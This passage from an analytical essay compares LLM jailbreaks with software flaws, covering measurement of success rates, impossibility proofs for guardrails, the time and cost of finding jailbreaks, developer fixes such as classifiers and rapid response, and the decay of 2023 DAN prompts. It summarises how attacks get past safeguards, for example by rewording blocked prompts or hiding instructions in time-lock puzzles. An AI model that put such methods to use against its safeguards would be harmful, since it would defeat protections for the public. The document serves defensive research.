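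But *p* is a number between zero and one, so calling a model "vulnerable" or "safe" requires choosing a threshold. Counting a model as vulnerable whenever *p* is above zero would be nearly useless. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, a model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could produce any answer to any prompt. Each wording of an attack also has its own *p*, and the number of possible wordings is unlimited. Testers normally have to estimate *p* by making many attempts, whereas a programmer can find a missing check in ordinary software by reading the code.

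At temperature zero, a model should either always answer a given prompt or always refuse it, though some models vary even at that setting. The result also holds only for that exact wording. The developer or user may run the model at a higher temperature, so a model that always refused at zero could still give the harmful answer in normal use.

Another possibility is that the relevant fact is the model's underlying ability to give harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make such answers less likely without removing that ability. They call this a hypothesis and note that their experiments did not examine the model's internal workings. If it is right, there is a stable fact behind the varying results, but it would hold from the model's release until its retirement, so every jailbreak on that model would have the same start and end dates.

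When researchers can't independently check whether a model has changed, chance alone can make a jailbreak seem to start or stop working. Suppose a jailbreak's success rate *p* stays at 1%, and a tester makes 50 independent attempts in January and another 50 in February. There is about a 24% chance that all the January attempts fail and at least one in February succeeds, which would look like a new weakness. The reverse is equally likely and would look like a fix. The record would therefore suggest a change nearly half the time, even though the model had stayed the same. An engineer could correct such an error about a software flaw by checking the code history, but a jailbreak tester would need a larger sample or the developer's own record of changes.

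## Whether jailbreaks run out, and what it costs to find one

Removing one flaw makes a system safer only if attackers can't easily find another that works just as well. Software researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether fixing flaws noticeably reduces the number left to find. Some mathematical arguments suggest that jailbreaks can never run out, but measurements on the best-protected models show that finding one can still become much harder.

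### Does fixing software flaws use them up?

Security researchers were putting a lot of work into finding flaws when Rescorla presented *Is finding security holes a good idea?* at a workshop in 2004. He reasoned that if this work was improving software, people should find fewer and fewer flaws in a given release as it aged.

Whether jailbreaks run out determines how much anyone can learn from the rate at which they are discovered. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws and searchers find a fifth of the remaining ones each year. They find 20 in the first year, 16 in the second and about 13 in the third. From these counts alone, an analyst could estimate that the program started with about 100 flaws, that about 51 are left, and that each has a 20% chance of being found in the next year. If the searchers instead find 20 every year, the counts put no upper limit on the number of flaws. The analyst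 could still predict next year's total, as long as people search equally hard, but could not estimate how many flaws remain or whether the fixes have made the program safer.

Rescorla modeled the rate of discovery at time *t* as *Nb*e^(−*bt*), where *N* is the number of flaws at the start and *b* is the rate at which people find each one. Alexopoulos and colleagues later fitted the same exponential curve to the lifetimes of flaws in open-source code.

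Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a US government database, and concentrated on the programs with the most recorded flaws. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered a program, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. After he removed unusable entries, 1,391 flaws remained.

He looked at four operating systems and found no statistically significant fall in the discovery rate for any of them. He then grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear fall. When he fitted a curve to all the flaws together, it sloped downwards and implied that people would find half of them in about 2.8 years. But he expected this method to exaggerate the fall, because many of the programs were too new to have any old flaws.

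Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant discovery rate, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. One of his four operating systems had only 39 recorded flaws, so he could easily have missed a moderate decline.

He also reasoned that if a constant rate means the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, two people are very unlikely to find the same flaw, so publishing one mostly helps attackers. He conceded that the chance of rediscovery could not be zero, and suggested that people might find a few obvious flaws repeatedly while a large remainder hardly shrank. The rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues later counted are compatible with that picture, but a limited supply would also be expected to produce them.

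In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They considered ICAT's version information unreliable, so they searched OpenBSD's change history by hand to find when each flaw had entered the code. People had reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version studied, and the researchers followed this group because later code changes could not add to it.

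Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the downward trend was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. The researchers also tried seven models of how reports change over time, and only one met their standards for fit and prediction. By that model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of the older flaws, and the expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42. The supply was shrinking slowly, since it took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of the older flaws.

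The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rescorla failed to detect a decline in several programs, while Ozment and Schechter detected one in OpenBSD, which had a longer and more carefully dated record. They chose OpenBSD partly because a constant rate there would have suggested that less careful projects were unlikely to show a decline either. The decline they found is harder to generalize, because other developers may not have worked as hard to remove flaws. They also warned that counting a bundle of fixes as one flaw, as they did, could exaggerate the trend.

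Later work supports their result for OpenBSD. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They concluded that both programs become less vulnerable over time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. So the number of flaws in old code can fall while new code adds more.

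All such counts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how hard people were searching. Reports could halve because flaws had become rarer or because half the searchers had moved on to another program. Ozment and Schechter said they would need to adjust for effort and skill but had no data on either, and Rescorla had the same problem. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and smaller numbers for two other projects. For Mozilla, the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More contributors may have produced more fixes, or more flaws may have drawn in more contributors, but either way the number of fixes is a poor measure of how many flaws remain.

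Ozment and Schechter suggested that the cost of finding a flaw might be a more valuable measure than the number of reports. Schechter had earlier proposed a market in unpublished flaws, where the price would approximate the labor needed to find one. Jailbreak testers often record their time or spending, so their data can be better in this respect than the data used in the software debate.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

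Hughes's view that jailbreaks are permanent rests partly on Vassilev's proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the proof's publication in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in June 2026. Vassilev's earlier preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), also contains the mathematics.

Vassilev treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. He then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of rules rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His unprovable statement is about length: "every program that prints this prompt is more than *n* bits long". The argument has four steps:

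1. If prompts can be any length, a policy forbids infinitely many of them, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt makes a longer one.
2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of all but a finite number of forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and possible proofs and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
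4. That search program consists of fixed instructions plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. (If *n* is a million, that is about 20 bits.) For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

The preprint therefore shows that a checker cannot establish certain facts about how complex a prompt is. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, but this does not follow from the proof alone. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, one that blocked every prompt would let no jailbreak through, although it would also make the model useless.

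Vassilev gives a separate theorem for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the two cases in its proof, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, so a checker's failure to prove it is not a weakness.

His conclusion may well be right for a less formal reason that he also gives. Guardrails have to interpret ordinary language, which is often ambiguous. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief, and the wording may not reveal which. Experience with language therefore gives us good reason to expect guardrails to make mistakes, but it doesn't prove that they must.

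Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They considered a filter that checks prompts before they reach a model. The filter must run significantly faster than the model and lacks full access to the model's internals. It must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, so it cannot simply block everything.

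The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that nobody can open it without doing a set amount of computing. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles but have not proved them secure, so the theorem assumes that secure ones exist. If a puzzle hides a harmful instruction and takes longer to open than the filter is allowed to run, the filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. A model with more computing time can open the puzzle and follow the instruction.

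Ball and colleagues prove that there are models for which no fast filter works. They do not prove this for every model, and they acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* claimed more broadly that jailbreaks will always exist if fewer computing resources go to safety than to capability. The theorem rules out a general method for making any untrusted model safe by putting a weaker filter in front of it. A particular commercial model might still be safe behind a particular filter, but no such general method could guarantee it.

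The researchers respond to the criticism that their work is contrived by citing a precedent from cryptography. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a type of flaw that people had thought was only of theoretical interest.

Ball and colleagues also have a result about filters that check the model's answers. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it concerns answers whose harmfulness is hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan that subtly excludes some customers. They note that a filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognize. A plainly written recipe for something dangerous is probably closer to this easy case, although an attacker may be able to disguise it. Their theorems also leave open what safeguards that use the model's internal workings could achieve.

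Neither Vassilev nor Ball and colleagues show how long it takes to find a jailbreak. An attacker can guess any password in principle, but a good one is still useful because guessing it takes too long. Similarly, there could be infinitely many jailbreaks, but so rare among all possible prompts that finding one would take years. The infinite set in Vassilev's first step is also a set of forbidden prompts, not successful ones. It is infinite because one can keep padding the same prompt, and most counting rules would treat the padded versions as variants of a single technique.

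Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for finding jailbreaks, and he expects guardrails to become harder to beat as developers add newly discovered prompts to them. He told NIST that the aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. Measurements are needed to show whether developers are getting closer to that aim.

### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

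Most published figures for how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards come from testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the institute, gave more figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, includes a more recent time from the same team. Anthropic's account of testing Fable 5 before its release gives the total number of hours spent without a success.

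| Target | Breadth of the jailbreak | Effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems, biological misuse | Universal, using a published weakness | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Later of the two systems, biological misuse | Universal, newly developed | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| Recent models from different companies | Not specified | About 30 minutes to 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| Requests that companies defend less heavily | Not specified | About 10 minutes | *State of Jailbreaks* |
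| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in spring 2026, hacking tips | Not specified | About 6 hours | The Star |
| Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026 | Universal | None found in thousands of hours | Anthropic |

The increase in expert time from 10 minutes to over seven hours is the clearest evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find. AISI describes it as a roughly 40-fold rise in expert effort and expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. The comparison covers only two systems, with one reported time for each, so luck may have affected the ratio.

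The two times also measure different kinds of work. On the earlier system, the tester found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent. On the later system, the tester had to develop something new. The comparison is still a fair one of what an attacker would have faced at the time.

The longer search does not show that jailbreaks are running out, as flaws seem to have done in OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter followed the same old flaws for years, whereas AISI tested two different systems. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards, including better refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to more work on finding and removing universal jailbreaks. A new classifier can immediately make the search harder, even if nobody has found and fixed the jailbreaks it blocks. To test for depletion, researchers would have to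 search the same model repeatedly, fix only what they found each time, and check whether the next success took longer.

The progress is also uneven. When AISI tested recent systems, basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some, while others took experts many hours to jailbreak. The same model could be hard to jailbreak for biological misuse but easy for other harmful requests, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Models with public weights were particularly hard to protect, because users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifier.

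More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In AISI's comparison, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its safeguards. An average over all models would therefore leave out most of what an attacker or a regulator would want to know.

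How hard a jailbreak is to find also depends on how broad it has to be. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025, and says the forbidden information these jailbreaks drew out was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. A narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one request or a few, can be much easier to find. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release, but within days of the release Amazon's researchers got the model to do security work it had refused.

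The Star doesn't report whether the hacking tips from ChatGPT came from a universal jailbreak, so the six hours can't simply be added to the series from AISI's earlier tests. It also reports that the team got a different system to give dangerous instructions after thousands of automated attempts. That is serious for that request, but one answer doesn't show that the method would work on other requests in the domain.

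Anthropic's thousands of hours are not directly comparable with AISI's seven either. Seven hours is how long one successful search took, whereas Anthropic's figure is a total for several organizations, including Anthropic, and some testers may have repeated one another's attempts. Still, AISI was among the organizations that tested Fable 5, and it had previously succeeded against every system it tried. The failure to find a universal jailbreak in so much testing suggests a real improvement, though Anthropic does not say how many of the hours were AISI's.

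### Measuring the cost in dollars

Hours of expert work are becoming a less complete measure of what it takes to find a jailbreak, because software can do more of the searching. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who uses such a tool may spend little time but a lot of money on computing and model access.

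*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore measures cost in dollars. Its basic figure is the average cost of a universal jailbreak, which is the total spent attacking a model in one domain divided by the number of jailbreaks found there. The researchers note that this average can mislead, since an attacker may need only one jailbreak and the count may include many variants of the same one.

Suppose testers spend $10,000 on each of two models and find 100 jailbreaks on each, for an average of $100 per jailbreak. On one model, the jailbreaks are unrelated and turn up at a steady rate, so an attacker could expect to spend about $100 to find the first. On the other, the testers spend $9,000 before anything works, then produce 100 variants of that one success for another $1,000. An attacker starting from nothing would spend closer to $9,000 to find a jailbreak on that model. The researchers separately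 estimate the cost of finding just one universal jailbreak, which is the figure relevant to an attacker's decision.

Mistakes by the automated grader also affect the cost estimate. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader in the leaderboard tests missed 21 of the 85 results (24.7%) that people had labeled as successes. If it missed the same share of universal jailbreaks, the estimated average cost would be about a third too high, because the testers would divide their spending by too few successes.

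### Software flaws are becoming cheaper to find

Finding a serious software flaw used to require rare skills and often a lot of time, whereas anyone who could write a sentence could try to jailbreak a chatbot. This difference has shrunk because the best-protected models have become harder to jailbreak and AI tools have made it easier to search code for flaws.

AISI tests models on tasks that include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks it rated apprentice level. By late 2025, the best models completed half of them on average, and one had completed some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience.

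AISI reported in 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. AISI also found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A capability that a company restricts with safeguards today may therefore soon be available in an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards.

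These results measure what models can do, but not how much it costs to find a flaw. AISI found cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill. It also found that giving a model more computing power changes its results, so a test with a low computing limit may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

Shehada and Qian reported computing costs of a few dollars for one Android exploit and hundreds for another. Those costs cover only reworking exploits for flaws that developers had already fixed in public, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Tools like this also help defenders, who can use them to search their own code before releasing it.

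Faster searching makes old software statistics less reliable as forecasts. If AI tools let people search code twice as fast, Rescorla's estimate of 2.8 years to find half the flaws would fall to 1.4 years. The rate of reports would double at first, then decline faster than before as fewer flaws remained. If the supply of flaws were practically unlimited, the rate would double and stay at that level. The next few years of data could therefore help resolve the dispute between Rescorla on one side and Ozment and Schechter on the other, but only if researchers record how much people and their tools search.

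## Whether a jailbreak can be fixed

Finding a flaw makes software safer only if someone repairs it, and time to patch and the window of exposure both end with a repair. AI developers also respond to jailbreaks, sometimes within a day, but their responses usually lower an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero.

### What a software fix does

A fix changes a program's code so that an input that used to trigger the flaw no longer does. In the phf web directory, the fix screened out the character that the programmers had missed. A developer can check the fix with a regression test, which runs the new version on the old malicious input to confirm that it does no harm. The developer then repeats the test on every later version, in case someone accidentally reintroduces the flaw.

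Running a test once is usually enough, because ordinary code nearly always does the same thing with the same input. One test can also cover many attacks, such as all the malicious images that relied on the browser's missing image check.

Retesting a jailbreak prompt once proves much less. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and had a grader score them. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five got both the lowest and the highest possible score. A single retest would also be little evidence of whether reworded versions of the prompt work. A fair test needs many attempts with many variants, and its result is the share of attempts that succeed.

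*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a filter that protects AI agents. The filter follows a written list of the kinds of request that users may and may not make. When a new attack appears, the developers divide the examples into separate pools before changing anything. They use one pool to work out the change and accept it only after measuring the results on the others. Variants from the same attack campaign stay in the same pool, because otherwise the filter could pass the test by recognizing prompts almost identical to the ones the developers had studied. The developers also count the legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocks, which a regression test for a software flaw rarely needs to do.

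### Four ways to respond

A developer can retrain the model, update a classifier, move the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request, or ban the accounts of people who use the jailbreak.

Retraining changes the model itself, so it can help even where no classifier is running. But it is slow and expensive. As a result, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) say in *JailbreaksOverTime*, the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

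A classifier is easier to replace, but it may miss attacks that look different from its training examples. In a test reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the safety classifier LlamaGuard blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe requests, but a much smaller share of 300 jailbreak versions of the same requests. The jailbreaks used attacks that were not in its training data. An update can also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did.

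The classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold set by the developer. Changing the threshold requires no training. Lowering it catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests. One of Piet and colleagues' classifiers caught 95.8% of jailbreaks when the threshold was set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, and 98.0% when it was set to block 1%. For every million harmless requests, the developer would have to block 10,000 instead of 1,000 to catch the extra 2.2% of jailbreaks.

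Banning an account stops one user, who may open another account, but the technique still works for everyone else. Bans make attacks slower and more expensive, so Clymer and colleagues count them as a time penalty in their safety case.

All of these responses require control over the system, and a developer gives up that control by publishing a model's weights. The developer can release a better-protected version later, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Many people also run old versions of ordinary software, but they usually have a reason to install the patch, since the flaw exposes them to attackers. With a downloaded model, the person who would have to install the new safeguards may be the one who wants to misuse the model.

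### How developers respond now

The best recent figures on speed come from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that uses a small classifier to screen the inputs and outputs of customers' models. Previously, staff discovered an attack, labeled new examples by hand, and retrained the classifier. This took a few days to two weeks per threat, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has done most of this work since April 2026.

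Staff still confirm a threat is real and supply at least 30 examples. An AI agent then writes about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new jailbreak technique, both halves imitate its style so that the classifier does not learn to block the style itself. A second agent checks the conversations and selects more of the kind the current classifier gets wrong. A third agent manages the retraining and decides whether the result needs more work.

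Ming and colleagues report that the classifier adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the product. Some of the threats were new harmful topics, such as help with gambling, and involved no jailbreak technique.

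Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours is much shorter than Project Zero's 52-day average for software patches. But the software period ends when a vendor releases a change that should stop the attack, while Sangfor's ends when it releases a classifier that has done well enough against the attack in testing. A round of updating also starts only after staff have confirmed the threat, so the 16 to 24 hours probably exclude the time before anyone noticed it.

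*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that updates itself without human work. It searches for new public collections of jailbreaks at an interval the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and adds examples from the more popular ones to its records. The search cannot find jailbreaks that people have kept private, and the defense can add a published one only after that jailbreak has entered a popular collection and the next search has run.

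A fast update is useful only if it works well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed results for an update to Anthropic's classifiers. The previous version had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer, and testers found two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. This is closer to a software fix than most responses to jailbreaks, because it addresses a cause that many attacks shared.

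They then paid testers to look for jailbreaks that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Classifier system | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
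|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The rate fell by about half, but there were few successes. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only two could easily be luck. The two-stage version had a similar rate, which is some further evidence that the drop was real, although the researchers had changed the questions and the payments by then.

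No paid tester found a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in full detail. However, expert testers outside that program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paid test alone would have made the version look more secure than it was.

In the final version, a classifier that uses very little compute does the initial screening by reading the main model's internal activity. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version without finding a jailbreak that got all eight answers in full detail. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, whereas an earlier version refused 0.38%. A better design can therefore reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which moving a threshold cannot do.

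Cunningham and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but one attack on the old system lowered its score to 32.3% and another lowered it to 49%. An update that left only such attacks working would still help. But because the two scores differed so much, the researchers expected that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce the model's abilities less.

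### What happened to the prompts of 2023

Researchers have also tested old jailbreaks on newer versions of a model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They used software to sort these into families of similar prompts, then tested prompts from 11 large families and 129 prompts from smaller ones. The test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, from malware to legal advice.

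They ran the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows how often each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question asked plainly | With a prompt from a large family | With a prompt from a smaller family |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The prompts were almost as effective in June as in March, but most had stopped working well by November. On the November version, 70.9% of the prompts from large families had a success rate below 10%. Three prompts from smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the update had not stopped some of the less common prompts from working.

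The update seems to have worked by recognizing the jailbreak prompts themselves, whatever the user was asking for. In the table, by November a user was about four times as likely to get an answer by asking plainly as by adding a typical jailbreak prompt. The plain rate is high partly because the model had always answered most questions on subjects such as political lobbying. But when Shen and colleagues combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the model refused those as well. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

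Such a safeguard is weak against rewording. After small changes in wording, the average success rate of prompts from large families rose from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the rate for the most effective prompts rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The researchers usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's earlier result.

The prompts worked on the 13 June version and mostly failed on the 6 November version, so these tests date the repair only to within nearly five months. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, dated changes more closely by repeating their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Most attacks on GPT-3.5 became weaker on 16 February 2024, when OpenAI switched users to a new version, while results for GPT-4, which kept the same version, changed little. Across the updates, prompts that stayed the same became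 less effective, but several methods that write new prompts for each version stayed fairly effective.

### The lifetime of a prompt and of a technique

A technique lasts as long as people can use it to write a prompt that works, so it can last longer than any of those prompts. Suppose users of the cooking assistant get dessert recipes by asking for them in the form of a story. The developer blocks each popular story after about 30 days, but for two years people keep writing new ones that work. If the developer blocked stories twice as fast, the prompts' average lifetime would fall to about 15 days, but the technique might still last two years.

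Software has a similar distinction between recognizing malicious files, as antivirus programs do, and removing the flaw those files exploit, as a patch does. Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, and the comparison fits the GPT-3.5 update well. For an update of that kind, the closest software equivalent to the response time is how long an antivirus company takes to recognize a new malicious file, rather than the time to patch.

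Chu and colleagues also tested eight outside defenses, such as classifiers that check prompts before the model sees them. No single defense stopped every attack. Running all eight together reduced the success rate of seven of the 16 attacks to zero. All seven used or started from existing jailbreak prompts, which gave them a pattern the defenses could recognize. Four attacks that did not start from such prompts still succeeded 17% to 34% of the time. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the combined defenses would have blocked.

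### Blocking a technique after one example

A developer would do better to block a whole technique as soon as it has seen a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether this is possible. Their best method has five steps:

1. The developer checks the model's answers after sending them and finds some that a jailbreak produced.
2. It collects one or a few of the prompts responsible.
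3. Another language model studies each example and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each technique.
4. The developer retrains the classifier that screens incoming prompts, using these imitations and a set of harmless requests.
5. It sets the threshold so that the new classifier refuses about as many harmless requests as the old one.

The researchers tried this with six techniques on three models. They gave the classifier one successful example of each technique, then measured how often new attacks got through. The success rate fell by 99.6% for new prompts of the same kind, and by 93.6% for altered versions of each technique that the classifier had not seen, which an attacker might try after being blocked.

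The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, the retrained classifier still let through about 12% of attacks across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per technique. A simpler defense that looked for patterns in the text also did well against the original techniques after one example, but much worse against the altered versions.

Even a large percentage reduction in an attack's success rate can leave a determined attacker with a good chance of success. If an altered attack worked half the time on a given request, a 93.6% reduction would lower its success rate to 3.2%. An attacker who made 22 independent attempts would then have about even odds of succeeding at least once. Peng and colleagues accept that this approach is not enough where a single harmful answer could cause great damage. They think it suits cases where each failure does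 little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to react.

The researchers also note that an attacker who knew how the defense worked might design a technique to get around it. Their experiment did not test this, because they chose their altered versions in advance. All five methods they tried also increased refusals of harmless requests, although the best one did so only slightly. Despite the paper's title, they measured how many examples a defense needs, not how many hours a response takes. Sangfor's figures provide some evidence about response time, though its staff start with at least 30 examples instead of one.

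### When the attacks change

A classifier can also become less effective as attackers adopt new jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues compiled about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests, with dates from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

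They then tried retraining the classifier every week. Having people label every new request would be very expensive, so they trained it on its own labels. The retrained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while blocking 0.1% of harmless requests, compared with 95.8% of jailbreaks for the unchanged classifier. Retraining on human labels produced the same result.

The method depends on attacks changing slowly, because the classifier has to recognize most new jailbreaks before it can learn from them. The researchers tested the classifier on two automated attacks that were not in their data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that had produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also works for other forbidden requests, caught 51% and 79%. It raised too many false alarms to be used for automatic retraining, but it could alert human analysts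 to new techniques.

The slow change may be partly due to how the researchers built the collection. They randomly sampled about 3,000 of the jailbreak attempts from only 76 prompts on one website, choosing them according to users' votes, and combined them with different harmful requests. Much of the change over time therefore reflects which of those prompts were popular. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the classifier. Attackers in 2026, with automated tools and a reason to avoid detection, might change their methods much faster.

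A classifier's miss rate can rise even while it blocks every jailbreak it has learned to recognize, if a growing share of attackers use new ones. To tell whether earlier repairs have failed, a developer has to test old and new jailbreaks separately, because a single detection rate for all of a month's attacks combines the two.

### Software patches are often incomplete

Software vendors also release patches that stop one attack but not variants of it. In June 2022, Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero reviewed the 18 zero-days that attackers were known to have used so far that year. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In some cases, the patch had blocked the known exploit's route through the code but left the underlying error in place, and attackers reached it by another route. In others, a later change to the program had undone a working patch. Project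 Zero had also linked a quarter of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 to flaws that were already public.

These figures cover only flaws that attackers used, and attackers have good reason to look closely at weak patches, so the figures do not mean that half or a quarter of all patches fail. But they do show that a patch's release date can be a poor guide to when an attack stops working. The GPT-3.5 update of 2023 resembles a bad patch in this respect, because it stopped the familiar prompts but left reworded ones working.

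The main difference is that nobody has identified an error whose removal would end a jailbreak technique altogether. Stone could say what the incomplete software patches had missed because engineers had traced the old and new attacks to the same error in the code. A vendor in that position can correct the error and add a test for it. Anthropic similarly tried to remove a shared cause of jailbreaks by having one classifier read requests and answers together, but experts still found universal jailbreaks for a later version of that design.

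Even an incomplete software patch usually stops the exact exploit that prompted it, however often an attacker tries. By contrast, the jailbreak prompts that GPT-3.5 mostly refused in November 2023 still succeeded about one time in ten on average. A vendor can later complete the patch and record the date, but a developer that has cut a jailbreak's success rate from 50% to 1% still has to decide whether that is low enough to call it fixed.

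## How a jailbreak leads to harm

Jailbreaking a chatbot produces an answer on the user's screen, and several other things have to happen before that answer can harm anyone, so a jailbreak can stay unfixed for a year without hurting anyone. Software statistics such as time to exploit, by contrast, depend on an event that harms someone, usually a break-in.

### From an answer to an attack

An intruder who used the flaw in the phf web directory breached the server in the same step, because the server ran the intruder's commands. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has not yet broken into anything. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks people should judge a jailbreak's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorized access, rather than by the technique.

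A jailbroken answer causes harm only if it is correct enough to use, it adds something to what the user could already find or do, and the user acts on it and succeeds. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of all jailbroken answers are correct enough to use, a fifth of those add something, and one in a hundred people who get such an answer carries out an attack. Then one jailbroken answer in 1,000 leads to an attack. An attack success rate doesn't measure the second or third step, and it measures the first only to the extent that the grader checks whether answers are correct.

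The correctness of a jailbroken model's answers is hard to study because few people can safely check instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

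Other jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less than that worst case. The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4 lowered its accuracy by less, and AISI's universal jailbreaks seem to have lowered accuracy very little. An attacker who can choose between techniques will presumably use the ones that leave the model's abilities intact, so the average accuracy across all known jailbreaks probably understates the accuracy of answers in a serious attack.

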